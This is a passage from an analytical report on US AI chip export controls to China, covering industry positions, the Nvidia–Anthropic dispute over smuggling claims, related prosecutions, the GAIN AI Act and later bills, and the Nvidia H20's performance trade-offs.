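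Amazon's and Meta's positions on chip exports to China are less clear. Both sent suggestions for the AI Action Plan. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* listed stronger chip controls among the requests of the companies it covered, but Anthropic certainly made that request, so the list doesn't show that Amazon or Meta did too. When the plan came out in July 2025, shortly after Nvidia announced the H20 reversal, Amazon welcomed the plan and urged the government to prioritise energy and data-centre infrastructure, without taking a position on the H20. Amazon and Microsoft later supported the GAIN AI Act, but their support is better evidence of their views on who should get scarce chips first than on whether China should get any.

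xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no witness at the May hearing, where Altman and Smith argued for wider exports. There is no good reason to assume that xAI agreed with OpenAI just because both develop frontier models.

### Can the caps go without more diversion?

Supporters of the diffusion rule thought it would make smuggling harder. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* described their concern about smugglers who obtained chips for China from shell companies in third countries. A cap can't identify those companies, but if a country may import only 50,000 chips under ordinary licences, smugglers there can divert at most that many.

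The rule weakened this protection because small orders did not count towards the cap. Ten front companies that each bought 1,700 H100s a year would have collected 51,000 in three years, more than the country's default allowance. Caps also affect honest buyers as much as smugglers. Countries with good customs controls would have had the same starting limit as countries with poor ones.

Each company addressed diversion somewhat differently. Microsoft relied on certified data centres and restrictions on their use, while OpenAI wanted to keep countries with bad records in a stricter tier. Google emphasised enforcement. Oracle argued that diversion from its data centres was hardly possible, because a cloud company keeps the chips and rents out only their computing power. Glueck wrote that Oracle knew exactly where its chips were and how customers used them, and that a cluster large enough to train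 a frontier model used too much power to hide.

Oracle's argument is convincing about theft, because a large American company has much to lose and little to gain by letting someone remove thousands of expensive chips. But a Chinese developer can train a model on a rented chip without removing it, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did in Southeast Asia. Physical security doesn't prevent this, so the cloud company must also check who its customers are and refuse some, which costs it revenue. Microsoft's proposal dealt with this better because it kept the restrictions on use.

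The argument also applies only to chips that trusted cloud companies own, which leaves out buyers such as Megaspeed. Oracle's good control over its own machines is a reason to give Oracle more freedom, but not to lift the limits on every buyer in the same country. The diffusion rule was meant to make that distinction through validated status, though the conditions may have been too strict.

Security conditions take more work to enforce than a cap. Officials can count licensed chips from the paperwork, but someone has to inspect a data centre repeatedly to know whether it is secure and its tenants are genuine. At the May hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether American cloud companies should get access to Malaysia's market if Malaysia certified that it would prevent diversion and the United States had some way to monitor this. Intrator agreed, and added that other technology would fill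 the gap if America stayed away. Neither explained how the monitoring would work. Just Security found that most of the submissions it reviewed for the AI Action Plan called for a stronger BIS, so there was wide agreement on the need for enforcement, though not on the caps.

The government didn't try Microsoft's proposed package. BIS stopped enforcing both the diffusion rule's caps and its security conditions, so diversion over the next 18 months isn't evidence of whether strong conditions would have been enough without caps.

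The rule of November 2026 came closer to what the companies had wanted. Its extra licence requirements for five countries resemble OpenAI's idea of a second tier based on diversion, and its exemption for buyers with an American parent gives some weight to Oracle's claim that American cloud companies can safeguard their chips. But BIS did not simply trust those companies to choose their customers, and it restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies everywhere.

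## The public dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic

Nvidia and Anthropic had disagreed about export controls since January 2025, but at first each argued its case mainly to the government. That changed on 30 April, when Anthropic published a summary of what it wanted from the diffusion rule. A short passage on smuggling got most of the attention. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs (the graphics processors Nvidia is known for) alongside live lobsters.

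Nvidia replied the next day. A spokesperson said American firms should focus on innovation and not tell "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways (Nolan, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, 2025). The spokesperson also made the more serious charge that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (TechRepublic, *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*, 2025). Journalists took this to mean that Anthropic was using policy to hold back competitors, and it is hard to read it any other way, although the statement doesn't name Anthropic.

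Anthropic answered that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company" and that the government had to deal with shell companies and smuggling. It didn't mention the smuggling examples involving lobsters and baby bumps.

### What Anthropic's sources support

Both stories came from published news reports, which Anthropic had cited in its longer comment to the Commerce Department, but neither is good evidence that anyone smuggled AI chips. The baby-bump story comes from a December 2022 report about a woman who tried to get more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors past Chinese customs. These processors are made for ordinary personal computers, and Intel could sell them in China without a licence. The woman was therefore not evading American export controls, although Anthropic's wording implied she was. She probably wanted to avoid Chinese import taxes.

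The lobster story dates from November 2023 and involves Nvidia graphics cards that drivers from Hong Kong had packed with live seafood. Anthropic did not say which cards they were. Nvidia makes cards for everything from office computers to data centres, and the United States restricted only the most powerful ones, so the seizure is evidence about AI chips only if it included restricted cards.

Some press coverage overstated Anthropic's claim. TechRepublic reported that Anthropic had described AI chips in baby bumps, but the company had written only "processors".

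Nvidia's reply was also a little misleading. A full rack of its newest chips weighs more than a tonne, but a single H100 card for a standard server weighs less than two kilograms. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese student had flown home from Singapore with six of Nvidia's advanced chips in a suitcase. Anthropic could have cited that case instead of the one involving lobsters.

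Anthropic's comment also described two larger operations. In one, a South Korean company sent China 53,000 banned American chips worth $12 million between August 2020 and August 2023. These cannot have been AI accelerators, because they averaged about $226 each and an H100 cost roughly a hundred times as much. More than two of the three years were also before the first broad controls on AI chips.

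In the other, more relevant case, Singapore prosecutors had charged three men with fraud over $390 million of servers, alleging that they misled the suppliers about where the machines would end up. At $23,500 a chip, that sum would buy at most about 16,600 H100s. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors had alleged a scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the charges were for fraud, and the connection to DeepSeek came from Singaporean media.

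Anthropic's best source was a January 2025 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which described several smuggling networks that regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million. Anthropic mentioned it in one clause near the end of the passage. The company had a reasonable case about shell companies and large consignments, but it led with its two weakest examples, which made Nvidia's rebuttal easy.

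### From Paris to the "outrageous lie"

The dispute became more personal at the Viva Technology conference in Paris on 11 June 2025. Asked about Amodei's prediction that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). According to Huang, Amodei thought AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang wanted companies to develop AI in the open and said, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

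An Anthropic spokesperson denied that Amodei had ever claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, and pointed out that he had called for a national transparency standard covering all developers, including Anthropic. Amodei called Huang's claim an "outrageous lie" on the Big Technology podcast at the end of July. He said that Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and its competitors come under pressure to do the same. Nvidia replied that lobbying for regulation against open-source AI would make the technology less safe and less democratic.

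Amodei had the stronger argument. Huang didn't quote any statement in which Amodei reserved AI for Anthropic, and a rule that binds Anthropic as well as its competitors is a poor way to gain a monopoly. A weaker version of Huang's criticism is more convincing. Amodei does want to keep Chinese developers from building the most powerful AI, and the controls he supports would slow DeepSeek, which gives away models that compete with Anthropic's. That is a fair reason to examine Anthropic's claims closely, but it doesn't affect whether smugglers were moving chips into China.

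### An investment and a comparison with nuclear weapons

Nvidia and Anthropic became partners on 18 November 2025. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips, and engineers from Nvidia and Anthropic would work together to make Claude run better on Nvidia hardware. Press reports valued Anthropic at about $350 billion, so the full $10 billion would buy Nvidia less than 3 percent of the company. Part of the money would come back to Nvidia through chip sales.

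Both companies had good commercial reasons for the deal. Anthropic needed more computing power than it could get from Google and Amazon, and Nvidia wanted business from a leading developer that relied heavily on other companies' chips. Neither gave up its position on China. Two weeks after the announcement, Chhabra asked senators to block exports of chips like the H200.

Amodei went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, a few weeks after Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. He told Bloomberg that the decision was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that he was criticising a sale by Nvidia, one of Anthropic's major investors.

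The comparison with nuclear weapons is poor. A single nuclear bomb can destroy a city and has no civilian use, whereas H200s mostly run chatbots and other software, and a few hundred of them would change very little. China also has its own advanced AI industry. Amodei's underlying point was that AI built with large numbers of chips may become decisive in war. Enriched uranium would have been a closer match, since it has peaceful uses and matters in large quantities, but Huang rejected that comparison too in his April interview with Patel.

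### Later exchanges in 2026

Anthropic again raised the issue of smuggling in its May 2026 policy paper, which attributed part of China's progress to smuggled chips but did not repeat the earlier anecdotes about baby bumps and seafood. In June, Marcio Aguiar, Nvidia's head for Latin America, denied that his region was a route into China (Patrick, 2026, *Nvidia denies Latin America role in China chip smuggling*). He said his office turned away buyers who could not say where their data centre was, but he also described companies from countries where Nvidia had never done business asking for large quantities. Such requests are what one would expect if smugglers were trying new routes. His denial also concerned only Latin America, while Anthropic's main claim had been about China's supply in general.

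In July the argument moved to Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese developer Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which outranked most American models. Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese AI over alleged theft of intellectual property, but Huang thought the alarm was misplaced (Stanciuc, 2026, *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*). Others in the industry accused Anthropic of pushing Washington to restrict open models. Amodei denied that his company had lobbied for a ban (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). According to the headline of ChinaTechNews.com's *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), he objected to selling chips to China.

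Publishing model weights and exporting chips are separate issues, because an American company can publish its weights without sending China any chips. For Nvidia, though, the two are connected. Free models let many more companies run AI on their own hardware, and *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* (Olson, 2026) noted that these companies would be customers for Nvidia and competitors for Anthropic.

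Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that by September Huang was suggesting the AI companies' warnings about cyberattacks were also a sales pitch. Anthropic does earn money from customers worried about security. But the same companies were asking for a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, which would cost them money and are hard to explain as a way to sell software.

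Huang and Amodei met at a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, people familiar with the conversation told the Wall Street Journal, and he replied that it was important to be honest. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relayed the account and added that the executives had just agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety. Shortly before, Huang had said that he wanted no new AI laws.

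Huang's resignation in November might have ended the personal side of the dispute, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, on 23 November. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board said it had heard from the US government and was confident he posed no national security risk. Anthropic had gone public the week before. Olson reported that Anthropic's share price fell on the news of his return, while other technology stocks rose. Yet *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit* (Garfinkle, 2026) had described his departure as bad for Anthropic too, because it strained the whole AI boom. A day's share price is weak evidence, but both reactions make sense for a company that needs investors to stay enthusiastic about AI and wants Nvidia to sell less to its Chinese competitors.

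### How much smuggling there is

While the two companies argued, the US Justice Department was bringing cases that resembled Anthropic's shell companies much more than its lobsters.

| Announced | Defendants | Goods | Scale that prosecutors described |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two people who ran a California company | H100s and other Nvidia chips | Tens of millions of dollars |
| November 2025 | Four people, in a Florida case | A100s, H100s and H200s | 400 A100s exported, further shipments stopped |
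| December 2025 | A Texas company, its owner and two other men | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million exported or nearly exported |
| March 2026 | A Supermicro co-founder and two others | Servers with Nvidia chips | $2.5 billion |

In the Florida case, prosecutors said the group had bought chips through a company that posed as a property business. In the Texas case, they said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors announced the Texas case on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said China could buy the H200 legally.

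The Supermicro case is by far the largest. The full $2.5 billion would have bought about 106,000 H100s at $23,500 each, but the true number must be lower because the money also paid for the rest of each server. All four cases began as accusations, and prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators find.

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because its researchers worked from reported cases and had to judge how many deals had gone unreported. A month later, the Financial Times concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. It based this figure on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge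 of the trade. The figure should be more reliable for the period it covers, but multiplying it by four may give a misleading annual total because the ban had made chips unusually scarce.

The think tank's median estimate of smuggled chips would be worth about $3.3 billion at H100 prices, or about 2.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year. That is a small amount for Nvidia but a much larger one for China. The roughly one million H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped there in 2024 had the raw computing power of about 150,000 H100s. If most of the smuggled chips were about as powerful as an H100, smugglers supplied China with nearly as much computing power that year as Nvidia's legal H20 sales did.

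Amodei had forecast that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The Supermicro case alone involved well over $1 billion, if the charges are true, and the median estimate for 2024 is about a third of $10 billion. He seems to have been roughly right about the limit, but smuggling has come closer to it than his essay suggested. None of the estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was legal for most of this period. Politicians often conflate smuggling and renting. In his opening statement at a December 2026 hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, moved straight from diverted chips to Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

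### How Nvidia's answer changed

Two weeks after the "tall tales" statement, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted Nvidia's AI chips and again mentioned how heavy the systems were. When the Financial Times published its estimate in July, Nvidia answered that building a data centre from smuggled products was a losing proposition because it services and supports only authorised ones. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips from data centres that smugglers had set up abroad, shown to inspectors and then dismantled. Nvidia called the idea "farfetched" but promised to follow up any tip.

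Large clusters break down often, so a buyer who can't call Nvidia for service will get less work out of the same chips. But Chinese buyers know this and have still paid several times the normal price on the unofficial market, so they evidently consider smuggled chips worth the trouble.

Huang finally conceded the main point on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him placing the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". *Huang's testimony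 contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (CBS News) compares his testimony with years of confident assurances. Two days before the hearing, in a closed session with House members, he had mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall.

The admission is consistent with the prosecutions, in which middlemen bought the chips and lied about where the chips were going. By late 2026, then, Nvidia had accepted most of what Anthropic said about shell companies in May 2025. Anthropic has not shown that Nvidia took part in the smuggling, and did not accuse it of doing so in its comment on the diffusion rule.

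The hardest question for Nvidia is what it knew about Megaspeed, which had bought billions of dollars of its chips. Huang told senators that Nvidia had tried to inspect the shipments, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. He said Nvidia eventually "got the impression" that Megaspeed was keeping some of the boxes from its inspectors. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, about a month after Nvidia had mocked Anthropic's smuggling stories.

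Blocked inspections are a warning sign but do not prove diversion. Huang said that Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled anything, and that Nvidia was investigating, as is the Justice Department. When Senator Warren accused him of lying about diversion, he answered that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board, but he denied giving her sensitive information.

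Huang told the committee that Nvidia had developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help identify where its chips are. This brings the company closer to the approach of the Chip Security Act, the tracking bill that Anthropic supports. Such a system could reveal that a server has moved from Malaysia to China if the buyer installs the system and leaves it running, but it would be less useful for chips that are not in use.

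The government may also have known more than it disclosed. Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick for failing to stop China from obtaining Nvidia's most advanced chips (PBS News, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026). A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). If officials had warned the company about Megaspeed, the letters should show when.

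## The GAIN AI Act: chip buyers against the chip seller

In the autumn of 2025 Nvidia also fell out with two of its largest customers, Microsoft and Amazon, over a bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for AI chips. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, on 2 September as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so members try to attach measures that might never get a vote on their own. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, who had both objected to the revenue share, introduced a House version on 31 October, and six senators from both parties introduced a separate Senate bill a week later.

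### Which chips it covered

The figure most often quoted from the bill is a TPP of 4,800, where the strictest category of controlled chips begins. The September text, published in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), includes the figure only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion, without legal force, that BIS should refuse licences for chips above that line. Tom's Hardware was therefore wrong to report that the bill treated any such chip as too powerful to export to any country.

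The November version, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), covered any data-centre chip that met at least one of several tests. A chip was covered if its total processing performance (TPP) reached 4,800, if its TPP reached 2,400 and its performance density 1.6, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its performance density 3.2. A chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second was covered whatever its TPP. The H20 fell just short of the other tests but met this one, because its memory runs at about 4,000 gigabytes a second.

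The bill would have allowed sales of these chips to companies located in China or another country of concern, or with a parent company there, only with a licence. To get one, a seller would first have had to make four promises about American customers.

### What an exporter had to certify

| The exporter had to certify that | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|
| It had publicly offered the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days and given them preference | Start-ups, universities and others without long-term supply contracts |
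| It had no overdue American orders for the same chip or a comparable one | Any American customer still waiting, above all the cloud companies with the largest orders |
| It could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause such a backlog, or cut production capacity for American buyers, within 12 months | Companies planning to buy the next generation of chips |
| It was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms | American customers negotiating with Nvidia or AMD |

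The bill required BIS to refuse any application that lacked the certification. It contained no waiver, so the president could not have set the requirement aside to help a trade negotiation. BIS could still refuse a licence on security grounds even if the certification was complete.

The clause on overdue orders was the most powerful. One late order from one American company could have blocked sales of a chip to China, even if the order was for a different chip, as long as the two used a similar production process or supply chain. The H20 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arguably do. But an order counted as late only if it had taken longer than "commercially standard" delivery times. If a year's wait had become normal across the industry, an order delayed by eleven months might not have counted.

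### The exemption for trusted companies

Unlike the September amendment, the November version let a "trusted United States person" send chips to its own data centres abroad without the usual licences, as long as it kept ownership and control of them and the country was not one of concern. In practice, a trusted person meant an American company that BIS had approved.

To qualify, a company had to meet security standards, undergo yearly audits or attestations and keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of the company. The Senate version also included a preference for chips from factories that help revive American chipmaking, a condition that the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) left out.

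Microsoft and Amazon would have gained most from this. GAIN kept the diffusion rule's requirement about computing power in the US but dropped its country limits, which is close to what Microsoft had requested in February. A foreign cloud company that wanted to build in the same country as Microsoft or Amazon would still have needed any licence the rules required.

### Who supported it

Microsoft publicly backed the bill. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff it supported the bill too. According to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*, which summarised the report, Anthropic had signalled support, while Meta and Google had not taken a public position.

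It is unclear why other AI companies stayed silent. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation and supported the bill, thought they were afraid of Nvidia. "They can move you to the back of the line," he said in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. He gave no example of Nvidia doing so. His theory would help explain why Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic did speak, since Microsoft and Amazon are too large for Nvidia to neglect and Anthropic runs much of its work on Amazon's and Google's chips.

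### Nvidia's campaign

Nvidia said it never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill tried "to solve a problem that does not exist". It warned that the bill would restrict competition worldwide in any industry using "mainstream computing chips".

This warning had some basis in September. The first text required a licence for sales to every country outside three groups of mostly friendly countries, and it made no exception for gaming cards. The November version required the new licence only for buyers tied to countries of concern, and it excluded chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres. These changes weakened the comparison with the diffusion rule.

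In its best-known phrase of the campaign, Nvidia called that earlier rule "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" that nobody should revive, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Nvidia also accused unnamed pundits of feeding Congress "fake news" about chip supply to overturn Trump's AI Action Plan. In its lobbying, the company presented the bill as the work of left-wing alarmists.

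Nvidia was right that some of the bill's outside supporters worry about catastrophic risks from AI. One of them, Brian McGrail, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But the bill itself deals with waiting times, prices and production capacity, not AI escaping human control, and its Republican sponsors included Tom Cotton, a China hawk.

The campaign startled Republicans who thought of the bill as their own. On *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Banks called the bill an "America First amendment" and said he didn't know how anybody could be against it. Banks was still angry more than a year later, when he told Jensen Huang at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

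### Was there a shortage?

The sponsors wrote that demand for advanced chips far exceeded supply, that Americans were waiting "many months, if not longer", and that production for China took up factory capacity. Huang had appeared to support the claim of a shortage on Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call, when he said that "everything is sold out". Nvidia later said that he had meant rented computing power in the cloud, not the chips themselves.

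Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that Nvidia had had more buyers than chips since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have come at the expense of a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell took the opposite view on a CSIS blog. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, thought long waits were normal for such complicated products.

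Nvidia responded that sales of the H20 had no effect on its supply of other products. That was true of the H20s it had already made and could not sell after the April ban, since it could not turn finished H20s into Blackwells. The claim is much less convincing for new production because, as McGrail told Transformer, the chips share components and factories.

Better evidence against a shortage came from the bill's own supporters. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told investors on 30 October that the bottleneck might be power, though it could later move to chips. A day earlier, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had said that in recent years her company had been short of space or power, not chips. If so, a place at the front of the queue was worth little to either company at the time, and the exemption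 for foreign data centres was probably the more valuable part of the bill. (Both companies donate to Brookings, which nevertheless opposed the bill they supported.)

But Nvidia could not easily claim both that there was no shortage and that the bill would do great damage. Without a shortage, it could have advertised its H20s, waited and signed the certification. Even if an American buyer had used all the time allowed to make a request and then to take steps to complete the purchase, that would have delayed the sale by about six weeks.

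The act also exposed exporters to legal risk. They would have to predict their backlogs a year ahead, and officials who already knew how the year had turned out could punish them for a misrepresentation. Brookings complained that the terms "backlog" and "reasonably foresee" were too vague, which is a fair criticism because Nvidia's forecast would depend on factories it doesn't own. Brookings also argued, plausibly, that a Chinese buyer would offer less if an American could take the chips at the last moment. Its further objection, that public notices would reveal Nvidia's deals to competitors, applies poorly to the November Senate bill, under which exporters would not have to publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices.

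### Security measure or industrial policy?

Howell's other main objection was that the bill had moved from national security to protectionism. The original controls kept the best chips from China because of what China might do with them, whereas GAIN would have restricted weaker chips according to whether American buyers wanted them. He described these weaker chips as otherwise unrestricted, but the H20 had needed a licence since April. His distinction is still sound. If the H20 is dangerous in Chinese hands, it remains dangerous after every American order has been filled, when the bill would have let BIS approve the sale.

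The sponsors did not really deny that they wanted to favour American buyers. Banks replied that this was the whole idea of "America First", and that it also served security by keeping chips from an adversary. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, combined the two arguments, saying that while supply was limited, every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use for its own research and growth.

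This reply is strongest when chips are scarce. Each sale to a Chinese company then takes computing power from an American one, so the bill would have helped the American lead by giving American companies more chips and Chinese companies fewer. When chips are plentiful, it would have done almost nothing to restrain China. GAIN was therefore a poor substitute for the fixed limits on chip performance that Anthropic wanted, though it was easier for Republicans to support after Trump had approved the H20.

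### How the bill dropped out of the defence act

The Senate passed its defence bill, which included a version of GAIN, on 9 October 2025. The House bill had no equivalent, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the provision.

The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. Transformer reported that David Sacks pressed lawmakers to remove it, arguing that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. Other officials told the sponsors that the Commerce Department already had the powers it needed. Nvidia also lobbied against the act, and it is difficult to say whether the company or the administration influenced the negotiators more.

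The final text of the defence bill, published on 7 December, left out the GAIN AI Act. The next day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025) notes that the House approved the bill by 312 votes to 112. The Senate approved it by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on 18 December.

In a July 2026 press release, reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks said that the January rule on the H200 had adopted GAIN's core principles. The rule caps a seller's shipments to China based on its American shipments, which is recognisably the same idea. But Banks had wanted a law, and BIS can change its own rule whenever the administration wants.

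### The successor bills of 2026

Congress tried again with the three bills that Anthropic came to support, which together went further than GAIN.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks leads in the Senate, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. For weaker chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access to the chips. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence. GAIN would have made the seller responsible for certification instead of the government. The new bill also includes language from Senator Dave McCormick against Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, which could cost cloud companies business that GAIN would not have affected.

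Cotton's Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, and exporters would have to report diversion or tampering. The MATCH Act, led by Republican Pete Ricketts, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they refused, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. Negotiators softened one part of the MATCH Act so that the Dutch company ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being completely banned from doing so.

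The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In August, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation sent House leaders a letter asking them to keep all three bills in the defence act. The White House was opposed, according to Semafor, which first reported the letter. Warren and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, were also in favour. The breadth of this coalition makes the "doomer" label even harder to apply.

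The White House opposed AI OVERWATCH even though Banks presented it as a way to write Trump's own ban on Blackwell sales into law. A statute would take away Trump's power to lift the ban himself, for example in a deal with Xi.

Most of the industry lobbied against the bills through trade associations. In September the Information Technology Industry Council and other groups told congressional leaders that even the impression of more government control over American technology was harmful, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). They could point to 2025, when China's regulators used proposals for location tracking against the H20. Nvidia then weakened this argument on 30 November 2026 by announcing that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government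 audits.

Tim Scott, whose banking committee oversees export controls in the Senate, endorsed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach them to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that congressional leaders might release the defence bill's full text within days. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill. At the hearing that followed Scott's decision, Banks asked Huang how Nvidia could now say it supported a measure it had fought so hard. Huang answered that he did not recall the comment.

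## Does selling chips to China weaken or protect the US lead?

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China protects the American lead in AI, while Anthropic says it gives the lead away. The dispute is over how much the chips add to China's computing power, whether sales slow Chinese chipmaking, and whether computing power decides who builds the best models.

### Why the H20 is both weak and strong

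In the summer of 2025, Trump called the H20 obsolete, while Anthropic said no Chinese chip had memory as fast as the H20's. Both were partly right, because Nvidia had cut the chip's computing speed but kept its memory fast.

The table compares the H20 with two stronger Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200, and with Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. The H20's specifications come from Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*, the memory speeds of the H100 and H200 from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the 910C's figures from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The last two columns show how many H100s would match a million of each chip.

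| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | H100s needed to match a million at arithmetic | H100s needed to match a million at reading memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 150,000 | 1.19 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 1 million | 1.43 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 3.2 | 760,000 | 960,000 |

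How fast chips do arithmetic usually limits how fast they can train a large model, because they use each number many times after fetching it from memory. A million H20s would therefore train a model about as fast as 150,000 H100s. In practice the H20s would probably be slower, because the developer would have to link nearly seven times as many chips, which would spend more time exchanging data.

The H20 can generate text faster than the H100 because it reads memory faster. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read them and only about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. An H100 does the arithmetic much faster but needs 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported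 before the H20's release that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models, which is close to the H20's 19 percent advantage in memory speed.

The H20's advantage disappears when a provider serves many users at once. The chip can read the weights once and use them for everyone's next token, so each extra user adds arithmetic but doesn't require reading the weights again. In this example the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users, and with 300 it is more than six times as fast. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip also has to read stored data about each user's earlier text.

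The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for much of the work of running finished models. It could also help train reasoning models, because they generate huge numbers of trial answers during reinforcement learning.

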